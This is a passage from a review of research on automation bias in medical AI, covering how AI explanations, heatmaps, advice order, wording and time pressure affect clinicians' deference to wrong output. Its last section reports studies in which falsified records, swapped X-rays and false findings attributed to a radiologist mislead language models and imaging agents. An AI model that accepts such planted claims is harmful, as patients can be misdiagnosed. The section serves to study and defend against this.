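Xu and colleagues give the example of an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had misclassified as melanoma. The LLM wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign for melanoma but can also occur in harmless moles. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a rationale draws laypeople's attention to certain features of an ambiguous picture, which they then see as the text describes. They acknowledge that their prompt may have given the LLM a confident tone, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the wording.

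The physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by at most about two points, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, and co-author Xuhai Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

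That may be true, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did equally badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower their accuracy there by at most about 11.5 points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show automation bias without changing the accuracy figures. The share of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would therefore be much more informative than the change in accuracy.

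The comparison between explanations is also uncertain for physicians. Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 when they saw a written rationale, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). Physicians who saw the rationale were better at judging when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

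### Heatmaps on the image

Marked images seem less persuasive than prose. Among the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study, adding a heatmap barely changed the harm from wrong predictions. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, adding a heatmap to the text removed much of the extra harm caused by the text alone. This may be because a heatmap can expose an error. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia but the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

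A mammography experiment suggests that the benefit could be large. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists worked first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

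For half of the shifted cases, the radiologists saw the wrong suggestion before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). For the other half, they decided first, then saw the suggestion and abandoned a correct decision for it in 61 of 180 readings (34%). With heatmaps, these figures fell to 32 (18%) and 31 (17%). The least experienced readers improved the most, but even the most experienced still erred in about one in six shifted cases.

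Heatmaps may account for only part of the halving in these errors. The radiologists always saw them in the last round, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more experience with the AI. No group repeated the round without heatmaps. The estimated effect is also smaller after adjustment. The counts for suggestions shown first imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following a wrong one by about 0.38, but the published adjusted figure is 0.56.

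Other studies are mostly favourable or neutral. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations of any kind improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller rise, from 79.9% to 82.7%, and 20 of its 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations.

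Averages like these combine results for correct and incorrect advice, so they don't show whether explanations helped clinicians reject errors. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* can't show this either, because all the advice in that experiment was correct.

### Whether the AI comes first

Xu and colleagues also had half of their participants give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half after. When the AI's diagnosis came first, more participants were "deferential," meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The largest increase among physicians, 19 percentage points, was in those who saw an LLM's written rationale. Xu described this to Columbia DBMI as "particularly strong deference."

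The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The definition of deference also counts some people who ignored the AI. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who paid no attention to it, and was right 11.5% of the time, would get all of those cases wrong with a probability of about

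$$(1-0.115)^{2.5} \approx 0.74$$

Roughly three quarters of such physicians would therefore count as deferential. Random assignment should have balanced skill between the two orders, so a real difference between them would still be informative, but the measure does not reliably estimate how many physicians deferred. By the end of the task, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

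In Pesapane's experiment, the error rates were almost the same whether the suggestion came before the radiologist had made a decision (36%) or after (34%). The two rates are not strictly comparable, so order could have mattered more than this small difference implies. The 36% includes errors that radiologists would have made anyway. Those errors are not counted in the 34%, but its denominator includes readings where the radiologist was already wrong and had no correct decision to abandon.

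Seeing the AI's opinion first can also help. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians scored slightly higher when the AI gave the first opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. If clinicians are generally more open to advice at the start, they will also be more open to wrong advice. That is a reason to consider asking them to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but these experiments do not establish how many errors this would prevent.

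### Instructions and descriptions

Advice can be worded as a recommendation of what to do or as a description of what the machine has detected. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested both forms on 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

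Some participants saw advice worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help." Others saw a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence." Given the rule about violence, both wordings meant that the participant should call the police. The advice came either from an unbiased model or from one that recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

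| Clinicians' advice | Odds of calling the police when the model favoured it, relative to when it did not (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Unbiased model, instruction | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Unbiased model, description | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased model, instruction | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Biased model, description | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

If a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases when the biased model did not favour it, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55%, and one of 0.87 would lower it to about 27%. Clinicians without AI advice showed no significant racial or religious bias. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and similarly higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the model gave descriptions instead, neither disparity was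 significant. The non-experts showed the same pattern.

Descriptions also weakened the unbiased model's influence, though the intervals overlap. Changing the wording might therefore not improve decisions if a model is usually right.

Part of the contrast may arise because, when the model's output did not favour sending the police, participants given instructions were told to send medical help, while those given descriptions saw no flag. The instructions therefore steered participants one way or the other on every call, which would widen the gap between their decisions even if each instruction had no more influence than a flag.

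A radiology report usually describes the image in its findings, and its conclusion often recommends a scan or a biopsy. If Adam and colleagues' result carries over, clinicians would be more likely to accept an error in the recommendation than the same error in the findings. The experiment tested decisions about calling the police, which differ a good deal from reading an X-ray, but it comes closer than most to varying only the wording.

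### Full reports and bare labels

The evidence on the separate features is uneven.

| Feature | Clinicians | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons in fluent prose | Made errors more convincing to non-radiologists, but apparently not to radiologists | Made errors more convincing |
| Confident wording | Not separated from other features | Not separated from other features |
| Clinical structure | Radiologists followed ranked lists more, but the errors differed between formats | Untested |
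| Heatmaps | Reduced deference to errors in one small experiment, with mixed results elsewhere | Little effect |
| AI before own judgement | Weak and conflicting evidence | More deference, but not significantly |
| Instruction instead of description | Increased deference | Increased deference |

The evidence for an effect on clinicians is strongest for advice worded as an instruction, followed by written reasons given to doctors working outside their specialty. So far, the evidence that an LLM's rationale persuades readers is much stronger for laypeople than for physicians.

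None of these experiments compared clinicians who read a full report with clinicians who saw only a label containing the same errors. The review by Sánchez found no direct test of fluent text, but it left out preprints and was not meant to be exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist. For now, the specific effect of a report's form can only be inferred from experiments on its parts.

Bare labels, such as the wrong categories in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, already influence readers so much that a full report may not add much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave twenty radiology residents detailed written descriptions of breast images, followed by an AI's percentage risk of cancer and a brief interpretation of it. When the estimate contradicted the description,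 residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45% of cases, compared with 77% when the two agreed. More advanced residents did about equally well in both situations (89% and 91%). The short AI estimate often influenced the junior residents more than the detailed description did.

A direct test would have to avoid comparing a long report with one word, because the report would contain more information. It could instead take a dozen statements about an X-ray, one of them wrong, and present them to some clinicians as a checklist ("fracture: absent") and to others as a finished report. The effect of form would be

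$$f = P(\text{error accepted} \mid \text{report}) - P(\text{same error accepted} \mid \text{checklist})$$

The researchers would need to make the same comparison for correct statements. A report that made clinicians accept more statements, whether correct or not, as the written rationale did for laypeople, could still improve their average accuracy.

Such a test would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 30% to 40%, it would need about

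$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{0.1^2} \approx 350$$

readings of wrong statements in each form, and more if each clinician contributed several. Spitzer and colleagues had between 92 and 210 readings with wrong advice in each format, enough to reveal the large difference with ranked lists but not a difference of ten points.

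## The effect of time pressure

A finished report takes longer to check than a single label, so the report format may matter most when the reader is in a hurry. Experiments that measured whether clinicians defer more to AI under time pressure have given mixed results, though writers on medical AI often assume that they do. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, names time pressure among the main causes of automation bias based on a risk analysis, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes widespread concern about it, but neither a risk analysis nor widespread concern measures the effect.

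### How haste could raise or lower reliance

Accepting a draft takes a second or two, while checking it against the image may take minutes. A radiologist who weighed one against the other would check a draft only if

$$p \times c \times H > v \times t$$

where *p* is the chance that the draft is wrong, *c* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *H* is the harm the error would do, *t* is the time the check takes and *v* is the value of each minute.

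Suppose the radiologist would spend an hour to prevent a typical error, so *H* is 60 minutes. The draft has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute check would catch 80% of errors. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes and takes 2, so the radiologist does it. When patients are waiting, each minute also delays someone else and might count as 1.5 minutes. The same check then counts as 3 minutes, so the radiologist skips it, despite trusting the machine no more than before.

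In this account, time pressure changes behaviour only when the radiologist believes the machine's error rate is in a middle range. If the radiologist thinks that 2% of drafts are wrong, a check is worth about one minute of their time, which is too little to justify it even on a quiet day. If they think that 20% are wrong, a check is worth almost ten minutes, and they do it however long the queue is. Experiments with very good or very poor machines might therefore find little effect of time pressure.

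Skipping a check for these reasons can be sensible, but it still counts as automation bias. The decision also depends on the radiologist's guess at *p*, which may be badly wrong.

Time pressure could also make clinicians rely less on automated advice, because using it takes time. Two studies of software that looks for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) found opposite effects on reading time. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median time per patient rose from 107 to 122 seconds with the AI, and a senior radiologist's rose from 89 to 103. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the mean reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the AI. Radiologists who are short of time therefore have a reason to ignore the first tool but use the second.

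All 18 participants in *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, said that speed affected whether they would use a program. Most were reluctant to use one that slowed them down, for instance with false alarms they had to check. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely said that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the software's benefits. Only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues showed that what radiologists say about trust is a poor guide to what they do, but a tool can't mislead radiologists who have stopped using it.

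Time pressure also makes people's own judgement worse. Because they are wrong more often, they disagree more often with an accurate machine. They may therefore switch to its answer more often even if they are no more likely to defer in any given disagreement.

### Experiments outside medicine

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people use an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and others' earlier paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), for the same increase in dependence.

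*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) has been cited as evidence that hurried people rely less on machines, but its results support that claim only weakly. In two experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage, with or without an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the participant inspected the image, and time pressure lowered accuracy with and without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the participant's own inspection, and time pressure lowered accuracy only in people working alone. The aid made up for the effect of haste in that experiment, which would be odd if hurried participants had been ignoring it.

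In a later luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much people searched as well as what they answered. They hid each X-ray behind a grey screen, and 45 novices uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. Some had 5 seconds per bag and the rest had 10. In bags without a weapon, participants stopped searching earlier when they were hurried, and also when they had an aid. But time pressure did not significantly strengthen the aid's effect on search, speed or accuracy.

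Rieger and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments set much stricter time limits, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. The luggage aid was also less accurate (85%) than participants working alone (88%), so they had little to gain by following it.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey ran a similar experiment in which people searched a simulated medical image for target letters, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made them worse at the task only when they worked without the aid. They searched less under time pressure and less with the aid, which suggests they followed its advice without checking thoroughly. Even so, people using the aid did worse than it would have done alone.

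Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, distinguished more carefully between switching answers and making errors. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The figures for first answers below are calculated from the published averages.

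| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers switched | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

Participants switched answers about 20% more often after 2 seconds than after 10. Hua and colleagues explain the increase by pointing out that participants also had about 15% more wrong first answers to correct. Most of the extra switching therefore probably reflects worse first answers rather than greater deference.

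Hurried participants also seemed to accept more of the system's errors (last column), but the differences were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two system errors in each condition. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed a similar pattern but no significant effects.

The faces had also disappeared before the system's verdict appeared, so nobody could look at them again. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a hurried first look, while the explanation based on the time and effort of checking is about a hurried check.

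Experiments may disagree partly because some show people the advice before they form their own view and others show it after. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of laypeople in which extra time had opposite effects, although hurried participants in both stayed closer to whatever came first. In the first, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the second, by Cao and colleagues, participants made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to give it up for the AI's recommendation.

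If clinicians behave the same way, time pressure should make them rely more on the machine when a draft is on the screen from the start, and more on their own judgement when the advice comes later. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, draws a similar distinction. It reports that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look at a case beforehand, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

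### Pathologists under a countdown

The most direct evidence from medicine comes from the tumour cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They assessed 20 images twice, first without AI and then with it. In each round, they assessed ten images under a 10-second countdown and the other ten without one. The order and the set of images with the countdown varied between participants.

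The researchers first planned a countdown of about seven seconds, based on a model of how long people need to think and type. Pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers changed it to ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. After three quarters of the countdown, the software blurred the image and the AI panel. Participants could still submit an answer after time ran out.

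| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (normalised weight of advice) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The increase in reliance was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). A regression that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

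The AI reduced the average error by about 3.1 points with the countdown and 1.8 points without it, though the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46). Everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may account for part of the improvement in both conditions.

Relying more on the AI under the countdown may have been the right response. If the expert's and the AI's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate average of the two gives the AI a weight of

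$$w = \frac{s_{\text{own}}^2}{s_{\text{own}}^2 + s_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

where *s* is the typical size of each one's errors. The countdown increased the experts' unaided error by about 13%, which increases its square by about 27%. If 0.48 was the best weight without the countdown, the best weight with it would be 0.54, exactly the figure that Rosbach and colleagues measured. The exact match is a coincidence, since the assumptions are rough and nobody knows whether 0.48 was the best weight in the first place. But the calculation shows that people could rely on a machine this much more without thinking any less carefully.

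Some of the measured increase in reliance may come from more variable estimates. Experts who have ten seconds per image probably give more variable estimates in both rounds, which alone raises the normalised measure. A noisier first estimate also predicts the second less well, so the regression will tend to put more weight on the AI's estimate, which was often close to the truth. A group that assessed the images twice without AI, with and without the countdown, would have shown how much of the increase to discount.

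### Severity and frequency

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, and suggest that this was because the experts relied more on the AI. To see how this could happen, suppose an expert first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI estimates 40% and the true figure is 15%. The cut-off for DNA sequencing is again 25%.

$$20 + 0.48 \times (40 - 20) = 29.6 \qquad\qquad 20 + 0.54 \times (40 - 20) = 30.8$$

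Both answers are on the wrong side of the cut-off, so each counts as one negative consultation. The number of negative consultations is therefore the same with or without the countdown, although the error is larger with it (15.8 points, compared with 14.6).

The increase in this example is only 1.2 points, but the measured gap was 8.4. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the group's first paper on the experiment, reports that reliance within the negative consultations was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. An increase of 0.07 would add 8.4 points to an error only if the AI's estimate were about 120 points away from the expert's, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Reliance may have increased most on the images where the AI was furthest off, but a general increase of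 this size can't explain the gap.

Chance may explain much of it. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference between them. The published standard deviations are 17.37 and 20.71 points, which allow a rough calculation:

$$8.37 \pm 2.03 \times \sqrt{\frac{17.37^2 + 20.71^2}{19}} \approx -4 \text{ to } 21 \text{ points}$$

The data are therefore compatible with a large increase in severity, no increase or a small decrease. The true uncertainty may well be greater, because the same experts and images can appear several times among the 38 cases. A few unusual cases could produce the gap. If four of the 19 cases with the countdown had an error of 60 points instead of 20, their average error would rise by 8.4 points.

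The finding about frequency is just as uncertain. The counts were identical, but a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the countdown might have halved the number of negative consultations or nearly doubled it.

A small increase in reliance would produce few extra negative consultations. In the example, raising reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 changes the verdict only if the AI's estimate lies between about 29.3% and 30.4%. Outside that range, the expert ends up on the same side of the cut-off at either level of reliance. Time pressure could therefore increase the AI's influence on every image and leave the number of negative consultations almost unchanged.

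A larger error in percentage points also does not necessarily harm the patient more. At either 29.6% or 30.8%, the laboratory would sequence a sample that has too few tumour cells, and the test might miss a mutation. The extra 1.2 points would matter only for a decision that depends on the exact percentage or has a cut-off between those values.

### False confirmation

Counts of negative consultations leave out false confirmation, in which the clinician and the machine are both wrong and the machine's advice makes the clinician more certain. In Rosenbacke's study of ear infections, almost no physician changed a wrong diagnosis that an AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors.

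The pathology group looked for false confirmation in the same experiment with 28 people (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). They selected the cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction and the final one was off by more than five points. In these cases, the closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's first one, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

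Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that it weakened the bias, perhaps because automation bias took over. But the same figures would arise without any confirmation bias. If an expert always gives the AI's advice a fixed weight *w*, then

$$\text{final} - \text{advice} = (1 - w) \times (\text{first} - \text{advice})$$

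A constant weight of 0.35 would produce a slope of 0.65, and a weight of 0.44 would produce a slope of 0.56. The fall in the slope may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured in a different way.

Rosbach and colleagues recognise that the slope alone can't establish confirmation bias, so they ran a second analysis. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first one and erred in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60, against 0.25 for the expert's own estimate. When the two were further apart, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.43 and the expert's 0.47. This is better evidence that experts favour advice they already agree with, although a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two estimates that are close together. They did not run this analysis separately with and without the countdown, so the effect of time pressure on false confirmation remains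 unknown.

Another proposed explanation is that time pressure made the experts less confident and therefore more willing to accept the AI's advice. Average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, a difference too small to explain much.

The three papers by this group describe a single experiment, so their agreement that clinicians rely more on machine-written reports under time pressure is not independent confirmation.

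### Emergency care

In an emergency, clinicians may have to decide before the machine has produced any output. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. Each had a limited time to assess 12 simulated cases of injured children and decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, both or neither. A recording described the patient step by step. In some cases a display summarised the information as it came in, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end of the recording. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

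Participants made about half of their initial decisions before hearing the findings of the physical examination. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

Clinicians who saw a recommendation seldom changed their decisions. When a wrong recommendation followed a correct decision, they abandoned that decision in only 2 of 31 cases (about 6%), far below the share of wrong suggestions that swayed radiologists in the mammography experiment. They also kept most of their wrong decisions after seeing a correct recommendation, correcting 15 of 66 (23%).

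This result fits the idea that hurried people stay close to whatever comes first, which here was their own judgement. The study didn't test that idea, because no group worked without a time limit. The participants might have kept to their own judgement even with more time. Emergency clinicians train to make fast decisions, and 12 of the participants said they ignored the recommendations, some because they didn't trust the system.

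Decisions were correct more often with the summary and recommendations than without AI support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). It is less clear that the recommendations themselves were responsible. Accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations (*p* = 0.47). Also, clinicians who chose their final answer before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for answers at the same stage without AI. The 64% excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, which explains part of the difference, but there were too few of them to explain all of it.

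Designers have to decide how early a system should give advice. Early recommendations can still influence what the team does, but they are based on little information, so more of them will be wrong. Later recommendations can be more accurate, but the team may already be preparing a transfusion when they arrive. A doctor who reads a machine-drafted chest X-ray report has the opposite problem, because the draft is usually finished before the doctor starts.

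### Countdowns and worklists

A countdown is a poor imitation of a busy shift, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Pathologists and radiologists can usually decide how to divide their time among their cases. A radiologist with an hour to read 40 X-rays has an average of 90 seconds for each, but can spend three minutes on each of the ten hardest and one minute on each of the other 30. A countdown prevents this, so it may exaggerate the effect of time pressure on hard cases.

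Dividing time in this way has its own risk when a machine writes the drafts. The radiologist has to judge which cases are hard before reading them properly, and can easily use the draft as a guide. A draft that describes a complicated abnormality will attract attention, but one that wrongly calls the lungs clear makes the case look easy, so the radiologist may spend the least time on the image where the machine missed something. A fixed countdown would not reveal this problem, because it allows the same time for every image.

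Real workload also lasts for hours and includes interruptions. A radiologist who takes a phone call halfway through an image returns to a complete draft without fully remembering what they had already checked. They might naturally rely on the draft for the rest, but an experiment with ten separate countdowns can't show whether radiologists do this.

Some experiments with written output, such as the NYU Langone study of hospital summaries and the trial by Qazi and colleagues, each gave all their clinicians the same time limit, so they don't show whether the clinicians would have caught more errors with more time.

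None of the timed comparisons used a full written report either, and the length of the output could change the effect. An expert can read "40%" in a second, so a ten-second countdown mostly reduces the time for examining the tissue. A 150-word report takes more than half a minute to read at an ordinary pace. Under a tight limit, the radiologist has to spend less time on the image, the report or both. Some may put the report aside and dictate their own findings, which would lower reliance. Others may skip to its conclusion, which often tells the reader what to do next. In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, advice phrased as an instruction influenced clinicians more than a description did, so a hurried reader who skips to the conclusion might see the most persuasive part of the report but little of the evidence for it.

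Hospitals that use machine-written drafts could study the effect of workload without imposing a time limit. Their systems generally record when each report was opened and signed, how many others were waiting and what the radiologist changed. If radiologists make fewer changes as the queue grows, they may be checking less, but they may also be dealing with the easy cases first or skipping cosmetic edits. To distinguish these explanations, independent radiologists would have to reread a sample of images from busy and quiet hours and count the errors left in the signed reports.

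## Wrong or tampered inputs

A compromised input is an image, record or text that is already wrong when it reaches the model, whether by accident or through tampering. A radiologist with plenty of time can check a draft against the image, but that check is reliable only if the image is.

Suppose a clerk has copied a line about pneumonia in the left lung into the wrong patient's record. That patient's new chest X-ray is clear. A model reads both the record and the X-ray and drafts "left lower lobe pneumonia, slightly improved." The radiologist skims the image, sees nothing that plainly contradicts the draft and signs it.

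Either the model or the radiologist could have stopped the error by giving the X-ray more weight than the record. The error becomes harder to catch once the radiologist signs the report, because the report then becomes part of the patient's record. The next model to write about this patient will have two documents in its input that mention pneumonia, one of them signed by a radiologist.

### False records and altered images

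The radiologist could have caught this error because the X-ray was intact. Suppose instead that the record is correct but someone has altered the X-ray to show a shadow in the left lung. The model reports the shadow. The radiologist studies the image for two minutes, sees the same shadow and signs. The report is just as wrong, but this is not automation bias, because the radiologist looked for evidence and weighed it. To catch the error, the radiologist would need other evidence, such as an earlier X-ray or the patient's symptoms.

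Automation bias does the most damage when the clinician has sound evidence available and doesn't use it. If the image has been altered, even a careful reader may well sign the same report as a careless one.

An X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name is a genuine image, and both the model and the radiologist may describe it correctly. Only a comparison with something else, such as an older X-ray that shows a pacemaker missing from the new one, would reveal the mistake. If the model's draft report describes only the new image, it gives the radiologist no particular reason to open the old one.

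### How models handle false text

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often 20 LLMs accept false medical claims (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026). They used real hospital discharge notes to which physicians had added one false recommendation, health myths from social media, and 300 short clinical scenarios. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). They accepted almost 47% of those in discharge notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models treated as ordinary medical guidance.

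The basic prompt in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, so the 47% failure rate applies to models that were told to look for errors. Hospitals usually don't ask for this when they have a model summarise a note, so the model might pass on more errors.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its truth does. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because they differed in their claims as well as their style. The social media myths included one about putting garlic in the rectum, which a model can probably recognise as false more easily than the advice about milk. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the clinical scenarios, although physicians had written those too.

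Tests that change the prompt but keep the claim the same provide better evidence. Models accepted more false claims when the user wrote as a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt argued that the claim was popular. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore be more exposed to errors in its records.

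A discharge note comes with no image that could contradict it. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models on the kind of conflict in the pneumonia example. They gave the models chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis.

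| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% |
| Text only | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% |
| Matching text, wrong X-ray | 82% |
| Matching X-ray, wrong text | 18% |

A model that ignored the X-rays would have produced almost the same results. GPT-5 answered correctly 83% of the time using only the text, so text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis should leave it correct about 17% of the time. With that text, GPT-5 was correct 18% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 17%.

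GPT-5 was much less accurate with the X-ray alone, so it could reasonably rely on the written record as long as the record belonged to the right patient. But a radiologist would naturally take a draft report as a second reading of the image. If the model has mostly restated the record, the report's agreement with the record isn't evidence that either is correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were vulnerable to false text on the right subject, but irrelevant text had little effect on them. Adding five reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, while the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

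The clinician who uses the model can also be a source of false text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) asked 21 versions of eight models to diagnose 61 published cases. In one condition, the models also received the reasoning of a clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. This lowered the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

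Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted a clinician's poor reasoning but followed false text about an X-ray. Differences between the tests may explain this. In the written cases, the model could check the clinician's reasoning against a full and accurate description of the patient. In the X-ray test, it had to check the text against an image, and models were worse at interpreting images. The clinician's reasoning also only left out the right diagnosis, while the swapped text supported the opposite answer.

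### A false finding with a radiologist's name on it

The signed report in the pneumonia example might influence the next model more than the clerk's original mistake did. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) describes a relevant small pilot that tested four Claude models as agents, meaning systems that can call other software while they work. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

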